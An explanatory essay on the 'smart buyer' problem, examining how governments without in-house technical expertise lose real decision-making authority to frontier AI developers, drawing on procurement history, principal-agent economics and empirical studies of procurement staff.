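# The smart-buyer problem in government direction of frontier AI developers

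## What it means for a government to be a smart buyer

Governments buy a great deal from private companies. The US federal government spent about $439 billion on contracts in the 2015 fiscal year, or 37.6 percent of its discretionary spending (the part of the budget that Congress sets each year), according to *Contracting Fairness*, a 2016 statement to a House subcommittee by the public administration scholar Donald Kettl. Some of that money went on ordinary goods that anyone can price in a catalogue, and some on things that few people outside the supplier fully understand, such as a new weapon or a large computer system.

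Scholars of public administration call a government body a smart buyer if it knows what it wants, can choose who should supply it, and can judge what it has received. The smart-buyer problem arises when a government understands the work it is paying for too poorly to do these things. It keeps the legal right to decide, but its decisions tend to follow the supplier's view.

The problem is acute in artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments buy and test these companies' models, and a state might one day run a joint project with them. Its influence over such a project would depend partly on how much its own staff understand about the technology.

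### Three tasks and one aircraft

To buy well, a government has to specify what it wants, evaluate what the supplier delivers, and redirect the work while it is under way if the first plan turns out badly or the need changes. Kettl's list is slightly different, consisting of specifying clearly, picking good suppliers, and monitoring quality. But picking a supplier draws mostly on the same knowledge as specifying and evaluating, since comparing bids means judging a product that does not exist yet. Redirecting matters a lot for a project that runs for ten years, though hardly at all for a box of printer paper.

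*Inherently Governmental Functions* (Hoe, Fenster and Dyschkant, 2018), a legal memo for a panel on defense purchasing, argues that if the Defense Department hires a company to develop a new aircraft, some federal employees must know enough to choose the project, judge its technical success and manage the problems that arise. Suppose the aircraft is a transport plane that has to carry heavy loads into short dirt airstrips in hot, mountainous country.

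A buyer that knows little about aircraft may ask for a payload and a range but forget to specify the runways the plane must use. Or it may ask a manufacturer what a modern transport plane should do, and get a description of the plane the manufacturer already wants to sell. Either way, the contract describes the wrong aircraft, and the buyer will get it even if the company is honest and meets every term.

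Then the company flies a prototype for a delegation of officials, and the plane takes off in 900 meters. An engineer would ask how much it was carrying and how warm the day was, because a plane needs a much longer run in thin, hot air. The uninformed buyer accepts the plane because it took off in 900 meters.

The buyer would have had trouble redirecting the company earlier, during development. Suppose the wing turns out heavier than planned. The company offers a choice between a smaller payload and a bigger engine, which would add a year, and recommends the smaller payload. That may be good advice, or the company may have reasons not to mention another option, such as building a new wing at its own expense. A buyer with no engineers cannot tell, so it accepts the recommendation, and from then on the company is deciding what the air force will fly.

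Real buyers struggle even with the first of these tasks. *What to Buy* (2013), a Virginia Tech dissertation on federal contracts for information technology services, draws on interviews with more than 20 senior executives from 11 federal departments and from industry, who consistently described defining requirements as difficult. The dissertation also compared over 200 contracts with the ratings of 120 federal technology investments. It found no significant correlation between the ratings and five features expected to go with better requirements, including the program manager's qualifications. That null result could have many causes, so the interviews are the stronger evidence.

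A government can also buy badly for reasons other than ignorance. Kettl told the subcommittee about a company that ran background checks for the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Part of the company's pay depended on how many security clearances it approved, and investigators later found that it had been certifying unfinished investigations as complete. Seeing the danger in paying by the case took no rare expertise, so closer attention to incentives would have helped much more than additional experts.

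### The Bell Report

The worry predates the term "smart buyer." In July 1961 President Kennedy asked for a review of how the government used contracts for research and development, and David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, delivered it on 30 April 1962. The secretary of defense, the head of NASA and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission were among those who signed the covering letter with him. The Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, reprinted that letter in full later that year.

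Federal spending on research and development had grown from $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and institutions outside the government did over 80 percent of the work. Bell and his co-signers' "fundamental conclusion" was that the government should keep relying heavily on contracts, but they said control of the programs "must be firmly in the hands of full-time Government officials". The government therefore needed its own scientists and engineers to specify, redirect and evaluate the work, which meant deciding what to undertake, who would do it and at what cost, supervising it, and judging the results.

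In the body of the report, in passages that Hoe and colleagues quote, Bell accepted that even the best government managers need to consult specialists, many of whom work outside government. He asked that officials be able to make proper use of the specialists' advice. According to a summary from a July 1962 House hearing, which Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* reproduces, without enough competence inside government, contractors' technical advice would become "de facto technical decision-making". This is what happened in the example of the imaginary air force with the heavy wing.

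Bell thought the government could lose its competence without anyone choosing to lose it. An agency might contract out one activity after another, each time for good reasons, and end up unable to manage its own programs. The letter describes "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of government laboratories and partly blames contractors' competition for scarce talent. The government paid the contractors, who offered better salaries than it did, and people who might have checked the contractors' work left to do that work themselves.

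The letter gives no count of scientists lost, so it is hard to tell from it how bad the erosion was. The signers also had a stake in the matter, since several ran agencies that wanted Congress to raise their employees' pay. Still, the Bureau of the Budget had sent detailed questionnaires to agencies, contractors, laboratories and universities. The Defense Science Board made its own inquiries and also found government laboratories weak, which it blamed on poor pay, trivial assignments and bureaucratic rules.

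The Defense Science Board disagreed with Bell on one point. Bell wanted "effective technical supervision" of contractors. The board feared that officials would end up telling contractors exactly what to do, which might suit a production contract but would shut out the creativity that research depends on. Yet it also wanted the government's laboratories to be strong enough to act as a "sophisticated buyer". These positions are more compatible than they may seem, because officials who understand a line of research have grounds for leaving it alone. Without that understanding, they can only approve everything or demand more paperwork.

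It is hard for a government to know which skills to keep. According to Acquisition Talk, Bell argued at the 1962 hearing that a government learns this only by developing things itself, so its own work has to overlap with the work it contracts out. This overlap is expensive and looks like waste in a budget.

The principle was briefly part of federal rules. In 1979 the White House budget office listed core capabilities in research, development and testing among the functions that federal employees should perform, reasoning that the government needed them for technical analysis and evaluation. Hoe and colleagues note that the 1983 version of the rule dropped this category without explanation.

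### Kettl and the limits of competition

Kettl named the smart-buyer problem in 1993, in *Sharing Power*. Reformers on the left and the right were then urging governments to hand as many functions as possible to private firms and rely on competition to make those functions efficient. Kettl replied that American government had worked through private partners in every major policy initiative since the Second World War, with far less success than the advocates of competition had promised.

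Kettl's explanation depends on how competitive the market is. In a competitive market, even an ignorant buyer has some protection, because rival sellers point out defects in each other's products, other customers drive bad products out, and the going price shows roughly what a thing is worth. Without rival sellers, the buyer has only its own judgment. Kettl held that government rarely buys in truly competitive markets, and that its troubles grow with the market's imperfections. Where competition is missing, government has to be a smart buyer or risk "losing its sovereignty to the private suppliers", in the words of the publisher's description of *Sharing Power*.

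Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, reduces Kettl's charge to three questions that governments had not equipped themselves to answer: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what they had bought. Kettl's evidence is a set of case studies that range from a federal telephone system to toxic waste cleanup, with nuclear weapons production among the extreme examples. These cases make Kettl's argument plausible but do not show how much of the damage came from ignorance, because the things that governments buy from one or two suppliers are often difficult to make as well as difficult to judge. A warhead program might go wrong even under the best-informed buyer.

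Kettl did think governments could learn. In his 2016 statement he reviewed the list of federal activities that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, considers most prone to waste and fraud. By his reading, half of the areas on the list suffered from poor contract management. Over 25 years the auditors had taken 24 areas off the list, and better contract management had been essential in half of those cases. In one success, the tax service replaced outdated data processing with a modern database by using expert contractors closely managed by its own technology officials. "Being a smart buyer requires smart employees", Kettl told the subcommittee, and he wanted the government to close its skill gap before it contracted out any more.

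### The intelligent customer

The usual British term for a smart buyer is "intelligent customer", which nuclear regulators have defined precisely. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the term to companies that operate nuclear sites, so the customer is usually a firm and the government regulates it. An intelligent customer can tell where and when it needs work done, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise and control the work, and review it before accepting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's narrower definition covers only specifying and assessing. The British definition is more useful for anything that takes years to build, because it includes control of the work in progress.

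ONR also describes how much a buyer has to know. If a contractor prepares the safety case for a reactor (the documented argument that the plant is safe), the operator must understand the limits of the analysis, be able to challenge it, and itself be able to present the argument to the regulator, but it need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis. Steven Kelman similarly writes in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that governments need not know how to produce what they buy. A buyer can therefore know less than the supplier but needs much more than a general familiarity with the subject, and a skilled negotiator with no technical background would not meet this standard.

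The people who meet this standard do not all have to be permanent employees. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, but it lets operators count selected contractors who work inside the organization under the organization's rules. It expects operators to plan for losing these contractors, especially if their skills are scarce.

### Customer, tester, director of research

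A government can have several kinds of relationship with a frontier developer, and each requires very different things of the government. In the simplest, the government is a customer, as the US Defense Department is when it buys the use of a model for military work. It has to specify what the model is for and evaluate whether it does the job. Kettl thought this type of purchase was easier because off-the-shelf products and their prices are more transparent. A customer for AI models can at least compare several sellers, but a list price reveals little about how a model will behave in an unusual setting. To redirect the developer, a customer can negotiate terms, ask for changes or switch to another seller, but the developer still decides what to build next.

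A tester examines models that it did not order. In the United States, the main tester is a small Commerce Department center that began as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and not long before November 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also works with the intelligence agencies, including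 the National Security Agency, the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests and researches advanced AI for the British government and has worked jointly with the American center.

A tester's job is almost entirely evaluation, and the evaluation is harder than a customer's. A customer wants to know whether a model can do a task the customer already understands, while a tester wants to know what a determined person could get the model to do, which no contract lists in advance. Testers do have to specify which dangers to look for and what result would count as alarming. But CAISI's published duties include no power to make a developer change a model, and developers can decline to sign its voluntary agreements.

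A government that directs a developer's research would need all three abilities at once. If it ran a joint project with AI companies, it would have to say which models to train and for what purpose, judge unfinished results, and decide whether to continue, change course or stop. Bell and his co-signers had this relationship in mind when they asked for officials who could choose the work, supervise it and assess it. A director would spend much of its time redirecting the work, which a customer mostly doesn't need to do and a tester has no power to do.

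ONR accepts that, before construction, the company that designed a new reactor may hold much of the knowledge about it. It expects the future operator to build up its own capability as the project advances, and to treat the designer as an outside resource throughout. A government that took over the direction of AI research could try to do the same, but it would have less time. A reactor takes years to build, and its design changes fairly little, whereas frontier developers release new models within months. By the time officials understood one system, they would already be making decisions about its successor.

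## Why the party that knows more tends to decide

In the example of the heavy wing, the air force had the legal right to choose, but the manufacturer made the choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will usually hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. Real authority therefore tends to go to whoever has the relevant information. The paper's examples include shareholders, who have limited control over their boards of directors, and presidents, who really control only a few of their governments' decisions.

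### A model of buyer and supplier

The model has a principal, who wants a project carried out, and an agent, who looks for a suitable one and then carries it out. The principal can stand for a government and the agent for its supplier. They have at least three possible projects, which at first all look alike to both of them. One project is best for the principal, and one, possibly the same one, is best for the agent, who cares about things like career prospects, reputation and an easier job. For each party, at least one project is so bad that the party would not risk choosing without knowing which project is which.

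The principal and the agent then each try to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, while the agent succeeds with probability *e*. Each can raise its own probability by trying harder, but the effort is a burden. An informed principal chooses its favorite project and can ignore the agent. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because it expects to gain from it and might do itself serious harm by choosing alone. In the simplest version of the model, the proposal suits the principal with probability *a*, which measures how far the two parties' interests agree.

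Let the principal's best project be worth 1 to it, and any other acceptable project 0. Before the cost of its own effort, the principal's expected gain is

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a*

The principal gets a payoff of 1 whenever it is informed. Otherwise, it gets 1 only if the agent is informed and the agent's proposal suits the principal. The agent decides when it is informed and the principal is not, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If neither party is informed, nothing happens.

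The agent's effort depends on how much the principal is likely to know, since an agent that expects to be overruled has little reason to do the research. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent raises its effort until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *b* is the value to the agent of its own favorite project. They don't specify a formula for the cost of effort. If it is *b* × *e*² ÷ 2, a common textbook choice, the agent's effort, *e*, equals 1 − *E*. The results below use this rule and assume that the agent's proposals suit the principal six times in ten (*a* = 0.6).

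| Principal's knowledge (*E*) | Agent's effort (*e*) | Principal decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.586 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% | 44% | 22% | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.650 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 0.824 |

A government with a 10 percent chance of knowing which project is best leaves 81 percent of the decisions to its supplier, even though it has the formal right to make them all. If it raises that chance to 50 percent, the supplier's share falls to 25 percent and the government's expected gain rises from 0.586 to 0.65.

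That is a small reward for a lot of learning, because the supplier reduces its effort as the government learns more. Had the supplier kept its effort at 0.9 while the government's knowledge rose to 0.5, the gain would have been 0.77. The supplier's reduced effort accounts for the missing 0.12. At low levels of knowledge this loss can exceed the benefit, so a government that knows a little does slightly worse here than one that knows nothing, and it has to reach *E* = 1/3 to do equally well. The effect is much larger if the two parties mostly agree. At *a* = 0.9 the government does worse than a wholly ignorant one until *E* reaches about 0.89, while at *a* = 0.5 or below every increase in knowledge helps. Expertise is therefore worth most to a buyer whose supplier wants something different. That general lesson doesn't depend on the textbook cost rule, although these thresholds do.

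The loss of initiative applies to work in which the agent searches for something new. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with monitoring for offences like embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer scrutiny makes people behave better. A government therefore risks discouraging a developer by directing its research, but not by checking whether it has kept its promises about security.

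A principal who knows less than the agent can sometimes do more than approve what the agent proposes. Suppose that one of the projects the agent might propose would harm the principal, and that the agent can provide hard information, meaning evidence the principal can verify without effort or expense. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one. A government that asks a developer to prove a model safe before release is using its formal authority in this way. This works only if the evidence is hard information. If officials cannot tell whether the developer ran the right tests, its safety case is only a suggestion from a party with an interest in the outcome.

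Overload, urgency and divided authority can each shift real authority toward the agent, even if the principal is quite capable of learning what the agent knows. A principal with too many agents cannot look closely at any of them. When a product will soon be obsolete, as is the case with frontier models, each week of checking uses up part of its short life, so the principal investigates briefly and approves. When several principals share authority, each may leave the checking to the others, or they may let the agent play them off against one another, although conflict between them can also give each one more reason to investigate for itself.

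All of this is theory, which Aghion and Tirole illustrate with stories about large companies. They admit that systematic evidence is hard to find because nobody has a ready measure of real authority. They suggest asking whom past decisions benefited, counting how often principals overrule agents, or finding out "who gets courted in the organization". Counting can make agents seem to have more authority than they do, because an agent who expects a refusal won't make the proposal.

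### Kings, officials and businessmen

Aghion and Tirole took their approach from the German sociologist Max Weber, who was thinking mostly about rulers and their civil servants. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber describes the political master as a "dilettante" facing an "expert", the trained official who runs the administration. He thinks it makes little difference whether the master is a people, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. For example, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's occasional ideas.

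In that story, the officials have the knowledge. Weber says private firms are the one exception, because they know their own field better than any bureaucracy does. An official who gets a statistic wrong loses nothing, he explains, while a firm that miscalculates loses money and perhaps goes out of business. Firms can also keep secrets more safely in their books than public authorities can in their files. So an official who deals with an AI company is in something like Frederick's position, and the politician who relies on that official's advice is one step further from the facts.

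Weber thought that being hard to replace was not enough to give anyone power, since slaves did not rule the societies that lived off their labor. He also thought that a constitutional king could control officials better than an absolute monarch could, because public criticism gave the king a second source of information, while the absolute monarch depended entirely on the officials. If Weber is right, a ruler's expertise matters less when other informed people are free to speak and have no reason to agree with the experts in charge.

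### What a contract leaves open

A contract between a government and an AI developer will be incomplete, meaning that it cannot say in advance what should happen in every case. Good lawyers and detailed drafting therefore cannot fully make up for the government's ignorance. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody can describe the projects beforehand, so the contract can settle only who will have the right to choose later.

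Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, treat the incompleteness of a contract as partly a choice. A buyer can pay for a more thorough design before work begins, or leave gaps and pay to renegotiate later. A thorough design for a simple building is cheap, so a fixed price works well and gives the builder a reason to keep costs down. For a complex project the buyer does better with a cost-plus contract, which reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, because the parties can then change the plan without fighting over it. But the supplier then has little reason to save money, and someone on the buyer's side has to judge whether each change is a good idea, which requires more knowledge as projects become more complex. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, a working version of the same paper, also applies the model to the choice between making and buying, and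 favors in-house production for more complex products.

Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts after signature came to between 7.5 and 14 percent of the winning bid, even though highway departments have long experience of buying asphalt. A contract to train a new AI model would leave far more open, because neither party can say in detail what the model will be able to do. Whenever the parties had to fill a gap, the better-informed one would have the advantage.

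### Why reading the reports may not be enough

Officials could perhaps catch up by asking the companies for more information, though how much this achieves depends on the people who receive it. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has signaled, "albeit inconsistently and ambiguously", that it wants to dominate AI by understanding it, and planned an executive order to help developers share more information with government cybersecurity programs.

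In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the organization already knows about related subjects. They cite earlier research in which companies that did their own research and development made better use of other people's findings. They also cite a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People learn to solve problems through long practice on similar ones, and brief exposure to a subject does little to help.

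Hiring a single brilliant adviser does not close the knowledge gap. Cohen and Levinthal discuss "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues, and point out that the colleagues need a fair amount of background to follow the translation. When a field changes quickly and unpredictably, an organization does better to have many people following outside developments than to rely on one. An organization that neglects a field early on may also be unable to build up the skill later, because it lacks the background needed to learn.

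This suggests that government staff who have never trained or tested a large model could read a developer's safety report carefully and still not notice that the most important test was missing. It also supports Bell's view that a government should do some of the work itself. But the argument may apply less strongly to governments, because Cohen and Levinthal were writing about companies that wanted to create new products, and judging someone else's work probably takes less expertise than inventing one's own. They also count knowing who knows what as a valuable kind of knowledge, and an agency with good contacts in universities can get a lot of that without training any models.

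### Can a buyer do without the knowledge?

Steven Kelman, who ran the White House's procurement policy office in the mid-1990s, accepts that governments should be smart buyers but argues that buying a product takes different skills from making it. A buyer has to plan the purchase, including specifying requirements and choosing incentives, then select the right supplier and administer the contract. On this view, a government that struggles to direct its suppliers mainly needs better contract managers, and an engineer who can train a language model may be of little use in that job. Kelman wanted agencies to treat contract management as a core competence. When he wrote, around 2001, NASA was spending 78 percent of its budget on contracts and the Department of Energy 94 percent.

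This is clearly right for many purchases. An agency can buy good office computers without knowing how to make one, because its employees will soon notice if the computers don't work. But Kelman's own list includes specifying requirements, and one of his examples of what governments buy is a fighter aircraft. Nobody can specify the requirements for one well without knowing a good deal about air combat and what engines can deliver. Kelman also wanted to replace many procurement rules with discretion. That makes technical judgment more valuable, because an official who may weigh quality against price, instead of having to accept the lowest bid, needs an opinion about the bidders.

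Competition can also protect a buyer who knows less than the seller, as Kettl accepted, provided that the buyer can compare what sellers offer and switch without losing too much. Payment by results can make up for the buyer's lack of knowledge if the buyer can observe the result and knows that the supplier's work produced it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus leads the agent to recommend the project that is best for the principal. The bonus also gives the agent more real authority, because the agent works harder and the principal has less reason to check, though the principal also has less cause to object. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, whose head office left the managers of its mature businesses largely alone, under strict budget targets. It stayed closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were too new and uncertain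 for good targets.

Frontier AI meets these conditions for some purposes. A government department that wants a model to summarize documents can test several on a sample of its own, have its staff grade the results, and switch to another company the next year. To do this, it needs competent managers and a little technical help. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that a government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage, but argues that the market is not winner-take-all from a government's point of view.

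Customer satisfaction and competition reveal less about qualities that customers don't see in ordinary use. Suppose three companies all say that their models will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. Most customers never ask for such help, so their satisfaction is no evidence that the claims are true. A competitor might expose a weakness in a rival's model, but it might also prefer not to start an argument about everyone's safeguards. The government can't sensibly pay by results either, because the result it wants is that a disaster does not happen, and years without one may only mean that nobody has tried to cause one. A developer that expects to make a fortune from its next model also will not change its plans for a modest bonus.

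The argument for in-house expertise holds only if the supplier's interests differ from the government's on something important and the government can acquire the relevant knowledge at a reasonable cost. Interests do differ on some things, as the Pentagon and Anthropic found in 2026 when they disagreed about military uses of Anthropic's models. On others, such as keeping foreign spies away from those models, the company and the state want much the same result, and Aghion and Tirole's warning about stifled initiative carries more weight. Developers also don't fully understand their own systems. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent that has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A company racing its competitors may be less frank, and officials who can't tell expert knowledge from a guess would then accept the guess.

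### Who would lead a joint project?

The argument matters most for a joint project between a state and the AI companies to build advanced AI, since this could remove competition and leave the government with no other developer to switch to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a project, led by the United States and its allies, and acknowledges that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

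Much of the recent discussion goes back to "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and their core researchers to move to a secure site. He wrote that the government would be "at the helm" one way or another, perhaps through an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

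Aschenbrenner had several reasons for wanting the government to hold formal authority. He thought it absurd to leave the most powerful weapon in the world under the command of a chief executive. He doubted that any private company could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service without government vetting and guards. He also thought competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety unless someone could make them all do it. These are good reasons, but they don't show that the government would have real authority. Aschenbrenner was "not confident that a government project would be competent". He recalled that the officials in charge of America's first uranium research took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000.

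In one of his own scenarios, tests of whether the next system is safe have given ambiguous results, and according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. Someone must decide whether the project should delay its next training run by three months. The president or a general would have the right to make that decision, but the project's scientists would have designed the tests and would be explaining what "ambiguous" meant to people who had very little time to check.

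In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis argued that a single grand project was unlikely and that the government would gradually gain control through policy levers such as oversight of a company's daily operations, limits on its customers, security rules, control over computing power, and shareholdings. Buying the industry outright would be extremely expensive and unnecessary, because a state can control the uses of AI that affect national security without owning the companies. One reader replied that a sufficiently frightened government would get round the legal and economic obstacles. The authors answered that policymakers might need three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers, and would probably try many of the levers in the meantime.

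Events up to mid-2026 looked more like this than like Aschenbrenner's project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes an executive order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine new models before release, and judges that the United States was not close to formal nationalization. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hoped that public ownership would align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. Both proposals address who should be in charge but leave open who would in fact make the decisions.

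Those who expect the state to lead usually point to its power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a government has far more hard power than any company, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take it over if it becomes too strong. Governments can also influence companies through the supply of chips. Under the plan for an allied partnership, the partnership would get the most advanced chips first, so governments would not need to ban private companies from training frontier models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If that is even partly true, the companies have a strong reason to accept the state's help in protecting their secrets, along with the conditions attached to it.

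The case for expecting the companies to lead is that a government's power lets it refuse but doesn't give it the expertise to direct technical work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, doing nothing is the one option whose value everybody knows. A government that understands very little can therefore always refuse, by stopping a training run, blocking a release or withholding chips. Refusing may be a bad idea, particularly if a rival country is close behind, but it takes little expertise. Officials need much more to choose between two ways of training a model, or to decide whether a strange result comes from a fault in the model or in the test, and they can't settle such questions by threatening to seize the company.

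A dispute in 2026 over Fable 5, a publicly available model made by Anthropic, had elements of both. The US government temporarily restricted access to the model because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The government's power to say no was real, but Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, had alerted officials to the possible problem, according to the public reporting that The Cairo Review relies on. Officials, intelligence agencies and companies then improvised a decision. This can be read as proof that the state depends on companies for information. It also suggests that the state need not depend on the developer alone, since a cloud provider can play a role similar to the one public criticism played for Weber's constitutional king.

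A formal takeover would not necessarily give officials more knowledge. If the researchers became government employees, they would still know more than the politicians and generals above them, which is the situation Weber described. They might also share less of what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an independent agent always benefits from helping the principal learn, but a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the principal's would rather keep quiet, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule the subordinate. Researchers could also leave. According to the Cairo Review, this is one reason China prefers to steer its companies rather than nationalize them, even though it has far more power over them than the United States has over its own. A nationalized company that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers.

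The Cairo Review lists loss of visibility among the things that could push Washington toward tighter control, for example if officials learn about a major training run too late or cannot evaluate it independently. The government would then be taking formal authority because it lacked information, and the takeover might make that information harder to get.

Secrecy, which the first camp counts among the state's strengths, could have a similar effect. Officials in a secret project would no longer hear from the outside academics, rival companies and journalists who might have told them that the project's scientists were wrong. They would be closer to Weber's absolute monarch, who heard only from his own officials. A project could guard against this by giving a second group of cleared experts access to everything and their own budget, but most of the people qualified for the job work for the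 companies.

Many joint ventures never clearly settle who decides. Donahue and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Public-Private Collaboration*, distinguish ordinary contracting, in which government keeps all the discretion, from collaborative governance, in which each side helps define the details of the goal as well as the means. Collaborative governance can bring in money and skills that the government lacks, but it also creates "more ambiguous lines of authority". Forethought would prefer to involve several governments to reduce the risk of autocracy, but this would make the lines of authority even more ambiguous. Each government might assume that another was checking the technical work.

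A division of labor might be the most workable answer. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal should keep the decisions it understands well from experience, and a state knows a lot about guarding secrets and fighting wars. The state could decide how to protect the models and what the military may do with them, and leave the training to the companies. But what a model can do for an army depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so the company would already have made some of the important choices before officials decided how to use the model.

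## What statistical studies of procurement staff show

Economists have found that government offices with more or better procurement staff generally pay less and get their projects finished sooner. Some of the estimated effects are very large, but nearly all of the evidence comes from roads, office supplies and routine services. Economists who study procurement have not measured real authority, which is harder to measure than prices and delays.

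### Why good buyers can look bad

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues examined cost overruns, delays and renegotiations in 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. They measured competence with an annual survey in which federal employees rate the quality of their own unit's work, and averaged the answers for each of 96 bureaus, the subdivisions of federal agencies. In a simple comparison of the two highest-rated and two lowest-rated agencies, competence appears to make outcomes worse.

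| Agency | Self-rated competence | Cost performance | Time performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Department of Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A contract that keeps to its original budget or deadline scores 1 for performance, and one that takes twice the planned money or time scores 0.5. NASA scores lower than the Department of Justice because it buys more complicated things, which tend to run late and over budget whoever is in charge. The study could adjust for the agency, the type of purchase, and the contract's initial price and length, but not for everything that makes a project hard. After these adjustments, staff competence seemed to help only slightly.

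To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that changed a bureau's competence without changing the difficulty of its contracts. They used employee deaths. They recorded whether a white-collar employee who was under 50 and earned at least $50,000 had died, since such deaths are rare and hard to foresee. They also recorded whether any of the bureau's white-collar employees had died in the state where the contractor was working. Bureaus with these deaths had lower ratings, and their contracts went worse.

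By this method's estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in competence cuts delays by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent, and renegotiations by about half, or 1.3 per contract. A rise of that size is roughly the difference between an average bureau and one that is better than five-sixths of the others. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranks around the top tenth, the government would have saved $14.7 billion, or about a third of all the cost overruns in the data.

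These estimates are seven to twelve times as large as those from the simple adjusted comparison, and there are reasons to doubt their size. A death can harm a contract through grief or extra work for colleagues, even if the office is as skilled as before. The authors answer that their survey question is broad enough to pick up any such harm, but then "competence" means almost anything that helps an office run well. Large bureaus also lose someone nearly every year, and some 91 percent of the contracts came from a bureau that had recently lost a younger, well-paid employee. The comparison group is therefore small and probably contains many small bureaus. When the authors compared each bureau only with itself in other years, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They argue that competence changes too slowly for that test to work over six years, and a comparison of longer-run changes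 did support their main result. The finding that competence helps seems fairly reliable, but the $14.7 billion figure seems much less so.

It is also unclear how much of this competence is expertise. Of the survey answers about working life, those on whether colleagues cooperated best predicted a bureau's rating, and on their own accounted for 83 percent of the differences between bureaus. Answers on the ability to recruit people with the right skills predicted less. The link between cooperation and ratings may exist only because people who like their office praise both their colleagues and their work. But a complex purchase needs lawyers, engineers and negotiators, and an engineer won't improve the contract much if colleagues never ask for advice.

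### Paper clips in Russia and roads in California

Another way to avoid the problem of difficult contracts is to study purchases so simple that price is most of what matters. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used 16 million public purchases in Russia to compare what different offices paid for the same narrowly defined items. Some officials bought for several organizations, which helped to separate the influence of the official from that of the organization. Together, the two accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices. The buyers who paid less did not get worse value in other ways.

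A 2018 version of the paper put the figure at 60 percent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. The larger weakness is that the method identifies good buyers by the prices they pay, without showing what makes them good. An official who overpays may not know the market, may not care, or may be taking bribes. One clue in the 2018 version is that effective buyers made it cheaper for companies to prepare and submit bids, which sounds more like good administration than technical knowledge.

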